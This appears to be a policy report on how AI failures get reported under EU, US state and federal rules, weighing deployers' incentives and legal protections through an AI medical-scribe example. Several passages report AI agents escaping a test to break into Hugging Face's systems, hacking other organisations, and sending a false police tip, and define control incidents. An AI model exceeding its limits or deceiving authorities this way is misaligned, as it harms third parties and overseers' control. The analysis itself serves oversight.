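The gap mostly disappears when one company makes both the model and the system. Under the amendments, that company reports serious incidents with its high-risk systems directly to the AI Office, with some exceptions, including medical devices.

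Developers could also learn of failures indirectly, through regulators. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident that companies report to them. If those reports name the underlying model, the AI Office could notice that several vendors with similar failures use the same one, and ask its developer about the problem. The developer would, however, be hearing of it fourth-hand.

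Most customers of a faulty model may have no duty to report failures at all. An insurer and a law firm might use the same model as the hospital. The law firm's tool is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the insurer's is on it only if the insurer uses it to assess risk or set prices for life or health insurance. Many scribes are sold as office software, and a scribe is high-risk only if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. Even then, the vendor would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

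### The EU code for the largest models

Article 55 requires developers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The rule covers only models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. If a vendor builds on a smaller model, that model's developer has no duty to report incidents.

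The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to comply with Article 55. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years.

Measure 9.1 of the code matters most to deployers. Developers that sign the code agree to help vendors, users and others report serious incidents to the developer or the authorities by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". The code therefore doesn't clearly require a developer to create a channel, and people who are told about a channel don't have to use it. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in press and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

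Under Measure 9.2, the developer's report to the AI Office must include the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and a root cause analysis describing the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. For the scribe, only the hospital and the vendor are likely to have those inputs and outputs, so the developer reports what it knows and records what is missing.

Under Measure 9.2, when a developer reports an incident that caused serious harm, it must include any related patterns it has found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The measure doesn't require a developer to file a report for a near miss alone.

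Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines.

| What the model contributed to | Days for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

After the first report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

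These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they depend on somebody telling it. Suppose a patient dies on 1 March after an AI scribe leaves out an allergy. The hospital links the death to the omission on 20 March and tells the vendor that day, so the vendor must report to the national authority by 30 March. The vendor has no deadline for telling the developer, so the developer's ten days may never begin. If the vendor tells the developer on 1 June, the developer's report is due by 11 June, more than three months after the death, and nobody has missed a final deadline.

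Enforcement is only starting. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### American state laws

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI system has broken out of its controls. Several states have rules for the developers of the largest models.

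California's SB 53 gives these developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. Fischer and Presta find that all three laws use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

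California's definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophes, such as a developer losing control of a model that then kills or injures someone, or harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A blank allergy line would almost certainly not count, even if the patient died. A hospital could report it to the state, because California accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but the hospital has no duty to report it or to tell the developer.

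Under Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, if a deployer sent the developer a credible report that a high-risk system had caused discrimination, the developer had 90 days to warn the state's attorney general and every deployer it knew of. One deployer's report could have led to warnings for all the others, and no part of the EU Act would have that effect.

The Colorado law required deployers to notify the attorney general, but not the developer. It covered only discrimination, and the "developer" could be the company that built the hiring tool rather than the one that trained the model. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to write such a rule than as a guide to what companies must do in late 2026.

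### The federal process

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The day after his appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur during the training and testing of advanced AI agents.

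The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover control near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. They set up channels for sharing information about both with the government.

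This is a better treatment of near misses than the EU's, but it covers a different kind of failure. The scribe that leaves out an allergy does its job badly but stays within its limits, so no one would call the omission a control incident. The practices also wouldn't apply to the hospital, because they are written for developers' own training and tests.

One of Hoefer's examples also shows the weakness of deadlines that start when a company learns of a failure. In July, an Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. This would have met a 15-day deadline that started at detection, even though more than two months had passed since the tip.

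### What the thresholds catch and miss

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident has been the most prominent test of the reporting rules so far.

California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that it was, because nobody died and the break-in did not clearly cause any of the other harms in the Act's definition.

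The code weakens that objection, since it explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI had signed it. But the code is voluntary, and it doesn't settle whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, the question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations, and that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

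OpenAI does not seem to have treated every incident as reportable. In September outside security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online store of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI is right, there was probably nothing serious to report, but the Commission had no report to check OpenAI's own judgement against.

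The table applies the rules to the Hugging Face break-in and to two failures of the scribe, assuming all the rules are in force.

| Rule | Pharmacist's near miss | Patient dies after a missing allergy | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, vendor (Article 73) | No | Only if the scribe is high-risk; medical-device law may apply instead | No, OpenAI was testing its own models |
| EU, developer (Article 55 and the code) | Only as background to a serious incident | Yes, once the developer knows its model was involved | Disputed; OpenAI reported it |
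| California, developer (SB 53) | No | Almost certainly not | No, according to state officials |
| Federal practices, developer (voluntary) | No | No | Yes, it fits the definition |

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems. The harm from the scribe is much harder to connect to a model, and nothing in the rules for developers would help a hospital or vendor make that connection.

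### Proposals for wider duties

GovAI, a think tank, wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure and share the lessons across the industry.

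These changes would have helped with the Hugging Face incident, where the investigations were voluntary and limited. They would help less in the hospital's case, because a developer can't report a near miss it never heard about, and GovAI's main recommendations do not include a duty for deployers or vendors to tell the developer.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should span the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't observe what happens after somebody downloads it. They would decide which systems to cover by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it controls, rather than by how much computing its training took. Under this test, a small model that writes notes in a hospital could be a higher priority for reporting than a large one that suggests recipes.

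One good argument against wider duties is the volume of reports. A hospital group that found and reported five blank allergy lines a day would send about 1,825 reports a year. If 43 such groups did the same, one fault in one product would generate more reports in a year than the nearly 78,000 complaints that a single NHTSA employee had to sort in 2014. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code were already asking for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people just to supervise a handful of developers.

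Vague rules also cost money, because a vendor that can't tell which failures are serious has to either pay lawyers to decide or report everything. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when the engineers knew could help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident.

These objections apply most strongly to reports to governments. A duty to tell the developer would be less burdensome, because the developer can merge 1,825 copies of the same complaint and has the engineers to investigate it. Lawmakers could require vendors to tell the developer about any failure that might injure someone and that they can't trace to their own software. They could also borrow Colorado's trigger, so that a credible report requires the developer to warn its other customers.

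Under that approach, the developer could keep the reports to itself, which is the weakness Takata exposed. To prevent this, a regulator would need the power to inspect the reports, though it wouldn't need to receive every one. The EU code already has signatories keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and a law could extend that to every failure report from a vendor.

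## Why deployers report failures or stay silent

If no law requires the hospital to report the missing penicillin allergy, it will probably compare what a report might gain with what it might cost. A deployer that considers only its own interests will report a failure if

q × v > c + Δp × L

On the left, q is the chance that the report leads to a fix, and v is what the fix is worth to the deployer. On the right, c is the cost of preparing and sending the report, Δp is how much reporting raises the chance that a court holds the deployer liable, and L is what the deployer loses if it is held liable.

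### A worked example

These numbers are invented. The hospital's vendor forwards half of the reports it receives, and the developer fixes one in five of the problems reported to it, so q, the chance that a report leads to a fix, is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. A corrected model would save the hospital $50,000, mostly in staff time spent checking notes. Reporting costs $1,000 because someone has to find the consultation and remove the patient's details. A lawyer for an injured patient might also use the report to show that the hospital knew about the fault, which adds 1% to the chance of losing a $1 million case.

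The expected gain is 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000. The expected cost is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1 million, or $11,000. The hospital stays silent because it would need another $6,000 to break even on reporting. The next table changes one term at a time.

| Term | Starting value | Reporting pays if the term is |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance of a fix | 10% | above 22% |
| v, value of the fix | $50,000 | above $110,000 |
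| c, cost of reporting | $1,000 | no value is low enough |
| Δp, added chance of liability | 1% | below 0.4% |
| L, loss if liable | $1 million | below $400,000 |

A simpler form would not persuade this hospital, because even a report that took no effort would leave it $5,000 worse off. For a harmless fault, such as a misspelt street name, Δp is close to zero and the effort of reporting matters much more. Deployers that think this way will report trivial problems more readily than dangerous ones.

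Δp is the hardest value to estimate, and it can be negative. The hospital's records already show that a pharmacist caught the error, so if another patient is hurt a month later, a jury may judge the hospital more harshly for telling nobody than for sending a report. A hospital whose lawyers expect this should report even if it thinks a fix is unlikely.

Deployers also have less reason to report a failure once they have made their own repair. Suppose the hospital tells its doctors to check every allergy line, and a corrected model is then worth only another $10,000 to it. The expected gain from a report falls to $1,000, which barely covers the cost of the paperwork even with no risk of liability. Gao and colleagues found that software companies usually respond to a failure with repairs of their own, so many of them may consider reporting only when they have little left to gain from it.

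### The benefit to other deployers

Suppose 100 other organisations use the same model and would each save $50,000 from the fix. The hospital's report would bring them an expected gain of 0.1 × 100 × $50,000, or $500,000. That is 100 times the hospital's own expected gain, but the hospital leaves it out of its calculation because none of those organisations pays it for the report. Some may be its competitors. Each of the 101 organisations can also wait for another to report, and if they all wait, the developer receives no report.

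The hospital's calculation also overstates the loss to society. Most of the $1 million would go to an injured patient as compensation. The hospital would lose that money, but society as a whole would lose only the legal fees and the time. The report could therefore be worth sending even if no other organisation used the model.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for AI developers and deployers. It adds damage to reputation, closer attention from regulators and business lost to competitors, all of which belong in L. A vendor probably worries about these more than a hospital does, since a hospital that learns of a fault can buy another company's scribe.

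### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Some legal duties begin only when a company learns of a problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives medical device manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury after they become aware of it, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The deadlines in the EU's code for AI models also start when the developer becomes aware of a problem, so a developer that gives its customers nowhere to send reports may never face a deadline.

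Knowing about a danger can also increase a company's legal liability. Under American product-liability law, a company that discovers a serious danger in its product after selling it may have to warn its customers. If it knew of the danger and ignored it, a jury may be able to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company, on top of compensation. Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to AI models.

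Suppose a developer has 500 reports that its model drops facts mentioned in passing, and then a patient dies. The family's lawyer will ask for those reports. If the developer had never invited reports, the lawyer would have to prove that it should have known about the problem, which is harder than proving that it knew. Companies in other industries have faced this kind of case. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lists disputes over undisclosed dangers in drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. One news story it cites, about the heart-device maker Guidant, is headlined "Papers Show Guidant Considered Warning Doctors of Hazards".

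A company can still be liable for failures it didn't know about, because courts often ask what it should have known. Some regulators also define a complaint so broadly that it is hard to avoid receiving one. The FDA counts any written, electronic or oral statement that a medical device is unsafe, unreliable or performs badly, including a remark to a salesperson over lunch, and manufacturers need a procedure for evaluating each complaint.

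Developers also have a commercial reason to learn about failures, since a model that leaves out allergies will lose customers. There seems to be no public evidence that a model developer has kept its reporting channels poor to stay ignorant. But the incentive to do so exists, and a developer that acts on it gives its customers less reason to report, because rarely answering reports lowers q and a hard-to-find form raises c.

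### How a duty to disclose could discourage testing

A law that requires companies to disclose what they know gives them a reason to learn less. Polinsky and Shavell examine this with a mathematical model in which each firm doesn't know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. Buyers know how dangerous such products are on average, but not whether a particular firm has tested its own.

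If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm got a bad result or never tested, so silence makes them somewhat suspicious, but less than a published bad result would. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm has to publish whatever result it gets, so buyers assume that a silent firm has not tested.

In a hypothetical example based on the model, a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm's profit, before the cost of any test, depends on whether buyers believe the product is safe.

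| What buyers believe | Profit |
|---|---|
| The product is safe | $81 million |
| The firm has not tested, so the risk is average | $49 million |
| The firm is silent and may be hiding a bad result | $42 million |
| The product is dangerous | $25 million |

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $81 million or $25 million, depending on the result, for an average of $53 million. A firm that doesn't test earns $49 million, so the test is worth $4 million. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests earns $81 million or, if it hides the result, $42 million, for an average of $61.5 million. A firm that doesn't test earns $42 million, so the test is worth $19.5 million. If the test costs $5 million, the firm will run it only if it can hide the result.

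Companies test less when they must disclose every result than when disclosure is voluntary, but under voluntary disclosure the public never hears the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society. They could not find a simple way to tell which one will be, and they did not measure the effect in any real industry.

Their result also depends on who pays for the harm. It holds if firms are not liable at all, or if they are liable only when careless (negligence). Under strict liability, firms pay whether or not they were careless, so buyers are always compensated and the risk no longer affects what they buy. The two disclosure rules then work equally well, unless buyers can also reduce the risk by using the product carefully. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* likewise finds that the choice between requiring disclosure and relying on liability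 depends on whether the firm faces substantial liability for the harm.

Three of the model's assumptions matter for AI.

- The authorities can find out, at least some of the time, what a firm knows. If they can't, a firm can hide bad results under either rule.
- Nobody regulates how much a firm tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could control testing perfectly, it should make disclosure mandatory. Real rules control it only in part. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.
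- Every firm sells a different product, so one firm's results say nothing about another's.

The last assumption is far from true for deployers that share an AI model. One hospital's discovery of a failure can protect patients at 100 others, which makes disclosure more valuable than in Polinsky and Shavell's economic model. But because each hospital can benefit from the others' discoveries, each also has another reason to let someone else pay for the testing.

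The theory applies better to some discoveries than to others. The pharmacist found the missing allergy in the course of her normal work, and a reporting duty would hardly stop pharmacists from checking prescriptions. But a hospital might stop paying someone to audit 1,000 notes a month if every error they found had to be reported and could be used as evidence in court. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the audit as well as the report, much as the EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to monitor them.

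### What happened when American hospitals had to report

The closest real test of requiring deployers to report failures is the American reporting rule for medical devices, which Congress passed in 1990. The rule, detailed in Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), covers hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities, but not doctors' offices.

| Event | Who must receive the hospital's report | Deadline |
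|---|---|---|
| A device may have caused or contributed to a death | The manufacturer and FDA | 10 working days after the hospital becomes aware |
| A device may have caused or contributed to a serious injury | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days after the hospital becomes aware |
| A device malfunctions but hurts nobody | Nobody | None |

If the scribe counted as a medical device, its manufacturer would be the software vendor, so the rule would not get the report to the model developer. The hospital also would not have to tell the vendor about the pharmacist's near miss, even though the vendor would have to report a malfunction that could seriously hurt someone if it happened again.

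Before the rule, little information about device problems reached anyone who could use it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked a national sample of hospitals about problems with ten kinds of device in 1984 and traced how far each report went. According to *Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987), the answers represented 1,175 problems. Hospitals reported about 51% of them to someone outside the hospital. Investigators found 12% in the manufacturers' central files and fewer than 1% in the FDA's.

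Many reports stopped on the way to the manufacturer. Hospitals made about 83% of their reports by word of mouth, often to a sales representative. More than half of the reports sent through manufacturers went only to a regional office, which might not have passed them on. Hospitals were less likely to report a problem that had injured a patient than one that had not, and one of the unreported cases involved a death. Fear of liability could explain this difference.

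#### Results of the new duty

The duty took effect in late 1991 and brought in far fewer reports than expected. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast that FDA would receive about 40,000 more reports a year. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that hospitals and other facilities had sent about 3,200 a year. More than half of these did not need to go to FDA, and 40% of the death and injury reports that did were late.

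Death reports are the better measure because hospitals have to send all of them to FDA. Between 1992 and 1995, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths and facilities reported 978. The gap of about 5,000 exaggerates the number of missing reports, since manufacturers then had to forward every case they received from health professionals, including those they believed the device had not caused. Hospitals had to report only deaths in which they thought a device had played a part. FDA never checked how many of the 5,000 the hospitals should have reported.

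The duty may have worked better than it appears from FDA's files. Manufacturers' reports to FDA rose from about 19,000 a year before the law to more than 70,000 a year afterwards, and some of the increase could have come from hospitals telling manufacturers about injuries. GAO could not tell how much, because manufacturers did not have to name their sources and a surge of complaints about breast implants accounted for nearly a third of the reports from 1992 to 1994.

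Later figures have the same weakness. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* (Mishali, Sheffer and Negev, 2026) notes that healthcare facilities filed only about 0.5% of the reports in FDA's database from 2005 to 2022, while manufacturers filed 96.5%. In Israel, health institutions filed between 3.3% and 8.6% of reports, although the country's medical device law is not yet in force. This doesn't show that Israeli hospitals report more often, because American hospitals send most injury reports to the manufacturer.

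Late reporting is easier to measure, and it persisted. HealthLeaders reported that government inspectors found facilities sent at least 42% of their reports to manufacturers late between 2003 and 2007. In December 2015, FDA inspected 17 hospitals and sent 15 of them a list of deficiencies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA Working to Enforce Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Hospitals* (2016). FDA had chosen hospitals where it already suspected problems, so the result is weak evidence about the average hospital.

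According to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*, Massachusetts General Hospital reported two deaths 10 and 18 months late. Another hospital did not report the death of a patient whose infection, according to the hospital's own test results, was probably connected to 14 others from contaminated scopes. A manufacturer needs reports of such cases to recognise a common fault.

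#### Why hospitals did not report

Many hospitals didn't know they had to report. In a 1993 study of 468 facilities in three states, only 46% knew the requirements, even though FDA had written to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals the year before. When FDA reviewed the written procedures of 119 facilities, only nine matched its guidance. Officials told GAO that staff changed jobs and their replacements never saw the guidance. Officials and representatives of the medical community also said staff worried about liability, particularly if a user's mistake had contributed to the problem.

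In a more recent survey, *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, American doctors' most common reasons for not reporting to FDA were not knowing how and not having time, each chosen by 68%, while 55% chose not knowing that they should. About two-thirds said they would probably report a suspected case, but only half thought the average doctor in their specialty would. The second answer may be closer to how doctors behave, since few people like to admit they would keep quiet.

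Fear of blame is strongest where people can't easily tell a faulty device from a mistake in using it. Doctors at Indian teaching hospitals described this problem in *Challenges to Reporting Medical Device-Associated Adverse Events*. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* (Mishali, Sheffer and Negev, 2025), based on interviews with 31 people in Israel, also found that uncertainty about the cause can leave it unclear who is responsible. An AI scribe makes the uncertainty worse, because an error could come from the model, the vendor's prompt or the microphone, yet the doctor signed the note.

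Some failures go unreported because the organization never identifies them. *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a national sample of hospital patients from October 2008. State rules required hospitals to report about 12% of the cases in which care had harmed a patient, but hospitals reported 1% of the cases. Hospitals' own incident systems had missed most of the cases that should have been reported but weren't.

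That study covered every kind of medical harm, not only harm from devices, but it still shows the main limit of the inequality, which assumes that a deployer knows about a failure and then decides what to do. Ward staff who never connect a rash with a blank allergy line never face that decision. A doctor or nurse who does connect them weighs different gains and losses from the hospital. A corrected model will save the hospital money, but the nurse who reports the failure loses an hour and may be blamed.

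### What might lead more deployers to report

The table applies each of five measures separately to the hospital in the worked example. Another possible measure, legal protection for reporters, would lower Δp.

| Measure | What it would take in the example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A fine for silence | More than $600,000 if 1% of silent deployers are caught, or $60,000 if 10% are | Little, because FDA has seldom enforced the hospital rule |
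| A contract that promises an answer | A chance of a fix above 22% | Higher reporting for devices under warranty or a service contract |
| A credit for each useful report | More than $6,000 | Proposals only |
| An insurer's condition | Cover for more than $600,000 of the loss, if reporting is a condition of cover | None found |
| Automatic reports | Lower costs alone are not enough | One hospital's electronic system, with other changes at the same time |

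#### Penalties

A fine raises the expected cost of staying silent by the amount of the fine times the chance of paying it. If the fine were about $20,000 a claim, the rate of Honda's first penalty, this hospital would report only if the regulator caught more than 30% of silent deployers.

The hospital rule is a poor test of whether fines increase reporting, because hospitals had little reason to expect a fine. Sanborn's *FDA zeroes in on hospitals that underreport medical device-related injuries, deaths* reports FDA's head of devices as saying that the agency had not previously enforced universal reporting by hospitals. After the 2015 inspections, FDA published the violations but planned no further action. Becker's Spine Review's *HHS Report Criticizes Oversight of Device Safety by FDA Device Center* describes an earlier finding that FDA rarely acted on late reports.

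Manufacturers also neglected their own duty to report. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers FDA expected to hear from reported in any given year, though some of the others may have had nothing to report. So the record shows that reporting is patchy when a duty is weakly enforced, but not how much strict enforcement would improve it. Fines also punish only those who knew about a failure, which brings back the incentive to stop looking for failures.

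#### Contracts and rewards

The best evidence that rewards encourage reporting comes from the 1984 hospital survey. Chelimsky told Congress that hospitals reported problems almost twice as often if the device was under a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement. A hospital with a warranty can expect a repair or replacement, and it already knows whom to call. But the age of the equipment may explain part of the difference, because hospitals were least likely to report problems they attributed to wear, and old devices are less likely to be under warranty.

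Most current AI contracts offer customers nothing in return for their feedback. If the developer promised to investigate every reproducible failure that could hurt someone, and this raised the hospital's chance of a fix from 10% to 30%, the expected gain would rise to $15,000 and the hospital would report. The vendor would also have to promise to forward the report. If the vendor forwarded everything but the developer still fixed only one problem in five, the gain would be $10,000, slightly less than the cost of reporting.

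A developer could also reward reports with bill credits, or let reporters test the corrected version first. Gailmard and colleagues suggest offering technical support and access to combined data from across the industry, so that a deployer could compare its failures with other companies'. These ideas are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested them on AI deployers. Credits could also attract worthless reports, so a developer should probably pay only for failures that its engineers can reproduce or confirm from the records.

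The easiest way for a developer to reward a report is to answer it. Representatives of hospitals and manufacturers told GAO that they didn't know how FDA used their reports, and FDA did not routinely share its findings with them. People who never hear what happened to their last report have little reason to think the next one will help. A developer could easily test whether replies lead to more reports by giving some customers a named contact and a reply within ten days, then comparing how many reports they and other customers send.

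#### Insurers

An insurer could make prompt reports to the developer a condition of cover. If the insurer also paid most of any claim, reporting would be less of a financial risk for the hospital, while staying silent could lose it its cover. An insurer that covers 40 hospitals using the same scribe also gains from a fix at all 40, so it has reason to consider some of the benefit to other hospitals that each hospital ignores.

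Insurers can notice patterns of failure, as State Farm did with Firestone's tyres in 1998. However, no study seems to have examined whether insurers' conditions lead to more reports to manufacturers, and some insurers may prefer fewer. An insurer about to defend a hospital in court, for example, might advise it to write down as little as possible.

#### Reports filed by software

Software can make reporting easier by filling in the date, model version and settings. The hospital described in *Establishment of a medical device adverse event management system for hospitals* recorded five device reports in 2010 and one in 2011 before its electronic system started. In 2012, the system's first full year, the hospital recorded 30 reports, 25 of them filed electronically. It had also reorganised how it managed such events in May 2011, so the software may not account for the whole increase. Staff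 still had to notice each problem and decide to report it.

A fully automatic system would remove the deployer's decision about whether to report a failure. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends exploring automatic collection of technical details from AI incidents, alongside mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. KFF Health News reported that lawmakers, health-policy experts and the FDA have proposed something similar for medical devices, with reports drawn from electronic health records.

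The strongest argument for automatic reports is that they could find failures nobody has noticed. Software could compare each recorded consultation with the finished note and flag a penicillin allergy that appears in one but not the other. The software would also make mistakes, and the vendor would need permission to process the recordings for this purpose. It would also create a dated record of every allergy the scribe missed, which a patient's lawyer could ask to see. Unless the law or the contract limits that risk, a cautious hospital may refuse to use the software.

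## Legal protection for those who report

In the worked example, the hospital stayed silent mainly because a patient's lawyer might use its report in court. Lawmakers can reduce that risk, as they already have for pilots, hospitals and companies under cyberattack. A *safe harbour* is a rule that shields a reporter from some penalty or liability. The term covers several protections, and each leaves the reporter exposed in a different way.

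| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality from the public | An agency giving the report to anyone who asks | The agency can act on the report, and a court can order the reporter to hand over its own copy | Some of the data carmakers send NHTSA |
| Privilege | A plaintiff obtaining the report or showing it to a jury | The original records and what witnesses remember | Hospitals' reports to patient-safety organisations |
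| Immunity from regulators' penalties | A fine or suspension for the conduct reported | Lawsuits and bad publicity | Pilots' reports to NASA |
| Immunity from civil claims | A lawsuit over the act of reporting | Usually, a lawsuit over the harm itself | Companies' warnings about cyberattacks |
| Protection from antitrust or contract claims | A competition case against rivals that share reports, or a supplier's claim that a report broke a confidentiality clause | Every other kind of claim | The same cyberattack warnings, for antitrust only |

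If the American reporting laws described below give civil immunity at all, they give only the modest protection of stopping people from suing the hospital for sending a report about the scribe. They don't give the more drastic protection of stopping the man with hives from suing over his reaction.

### What courts do without a special law

After the man's reaction, the hospital told its doctors to check every allergy line. If he sues, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents his lawyer from using that instruction to prove that the hospital was careless or the product defective. Without this rule, companies might put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. The lawyer can still use the instruction for other purposes, such as showing that a check was feasible if the hospital claims it wasn't.

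The rule covers only measures taken after the injury that led to the lawsuit. If the hospital gave the instruction after the pharmacist's catch but before the man's reaction, the jury can hear about it. State rules also vary. California's courts, for example, don't apply their version to strict-liability claims over defective products.

The hospital's report to the vendor gets much less protection. Federal courts have generally treated an investigation or report as separate from the repair that follows it, so Rule 407 doesn't exclude the report. In *discovery*, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, the man's lawyer can demand any relevant document that isn't privileged, including support tickets and emails. The rule against hearsay also doesn't exclude a party's own statements when the other side offers them. If the man sues the developer instead, he can use the same report to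 show that the developer had been warned.

Involving lawyers would change little. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule covers documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule covers a routine report to a supplier. Sending a privileged memo to the supplier would usually give up the attorney–client privilege, and even if the memo stayed privileged, the man's lawyer could still ask the pharmacist what she saw. American evidence law gives a company more protection when it fixes its product than when it tells someone else that the product needs fixing.

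Congress made an exception for medical devices in 1990. If a hospital files a device report that the law requires, private parties can't use the report in a civil lawsuit unless the person who made it knew it was false. This protection covers reports to manufacturers as well as to the FDA, so it is the closest American law comes to protecting a deployer's report.

The legal protection doesn't seem to have increased reporting much, since hospitals still sent far fewer reports than expected. Many hospitals didn't know they had a duty to report, so they probably didn't know about the protection either.

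### Confidentiality: the cars' early-warning data

The TREAD Act restricts when NHTSA may disclose early-warning data, and carmakers and consumer groups soon disagreed about the scope of that restriction. In 2003 NHTSA decided to keep whole categories of the data confidential because publishing them could help manufacturers' competitors, and the consumer group Public Citizen sued. The Rubber Manufacturers Association, which represented tyre makers, argued that the Act exempted all early-warning data from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records.

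In 2008, in *Public Citizen v. Rubber Manufacturers Association*, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the association's argument that the TREAD Act overrode the public-records law. The court held that the Act limited a different power to disclose information, so NHTSA could withhold the data only under the public-records law's ordinary exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

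Even after the ruling, field reports, consumer complaints to manufacturers and warranty claims stay confidential as whole categories under a rule NHTSA had issued in 2007. Production figures for cars and claims of death, injury and property damage are generally public, except for details that identify people. The public can therefore see that somebody has blamed a car for a death, but can't read the engineer's field report on the stalls that came before it.

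Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check the reports for problems that regulators missed. In the GM case, the state trooper could search owners' complaints on NHTSA's website, but not GM's field reports. No one can know whether an outsider with access to those reports would have noticed what NHTSA's own staff missed.

This kind of confidentiality gives those who report little protection in court. It binds NHTSA, but a plaintiff can still demand the documents from the manufacturer. If a regulator collected copies of AI failure reports on the same terms, the hospital's name might stay out of the newspapers, but the man's lawyer could still ask the hospital for its copy.

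### Privilege: the Patient Safety Act

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals much stronger protection if they report to a *patient-safety organisation*, an independent body that the federal government lists for the purpose. The hospital collects the information in an internal reporting system and sends it to the organisation, which looks for patterns across hospitals. With narrow exceptions, nobody can then obtain the report or use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or disciplinary case. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it can face a fine.

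The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith. This matters to the pharmacist, who may fear her manager more than a lawsuit. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists whistleblower protections among the rules that California and the EU apply to developers, but California's protect the developers' own staff, so they would not help her.

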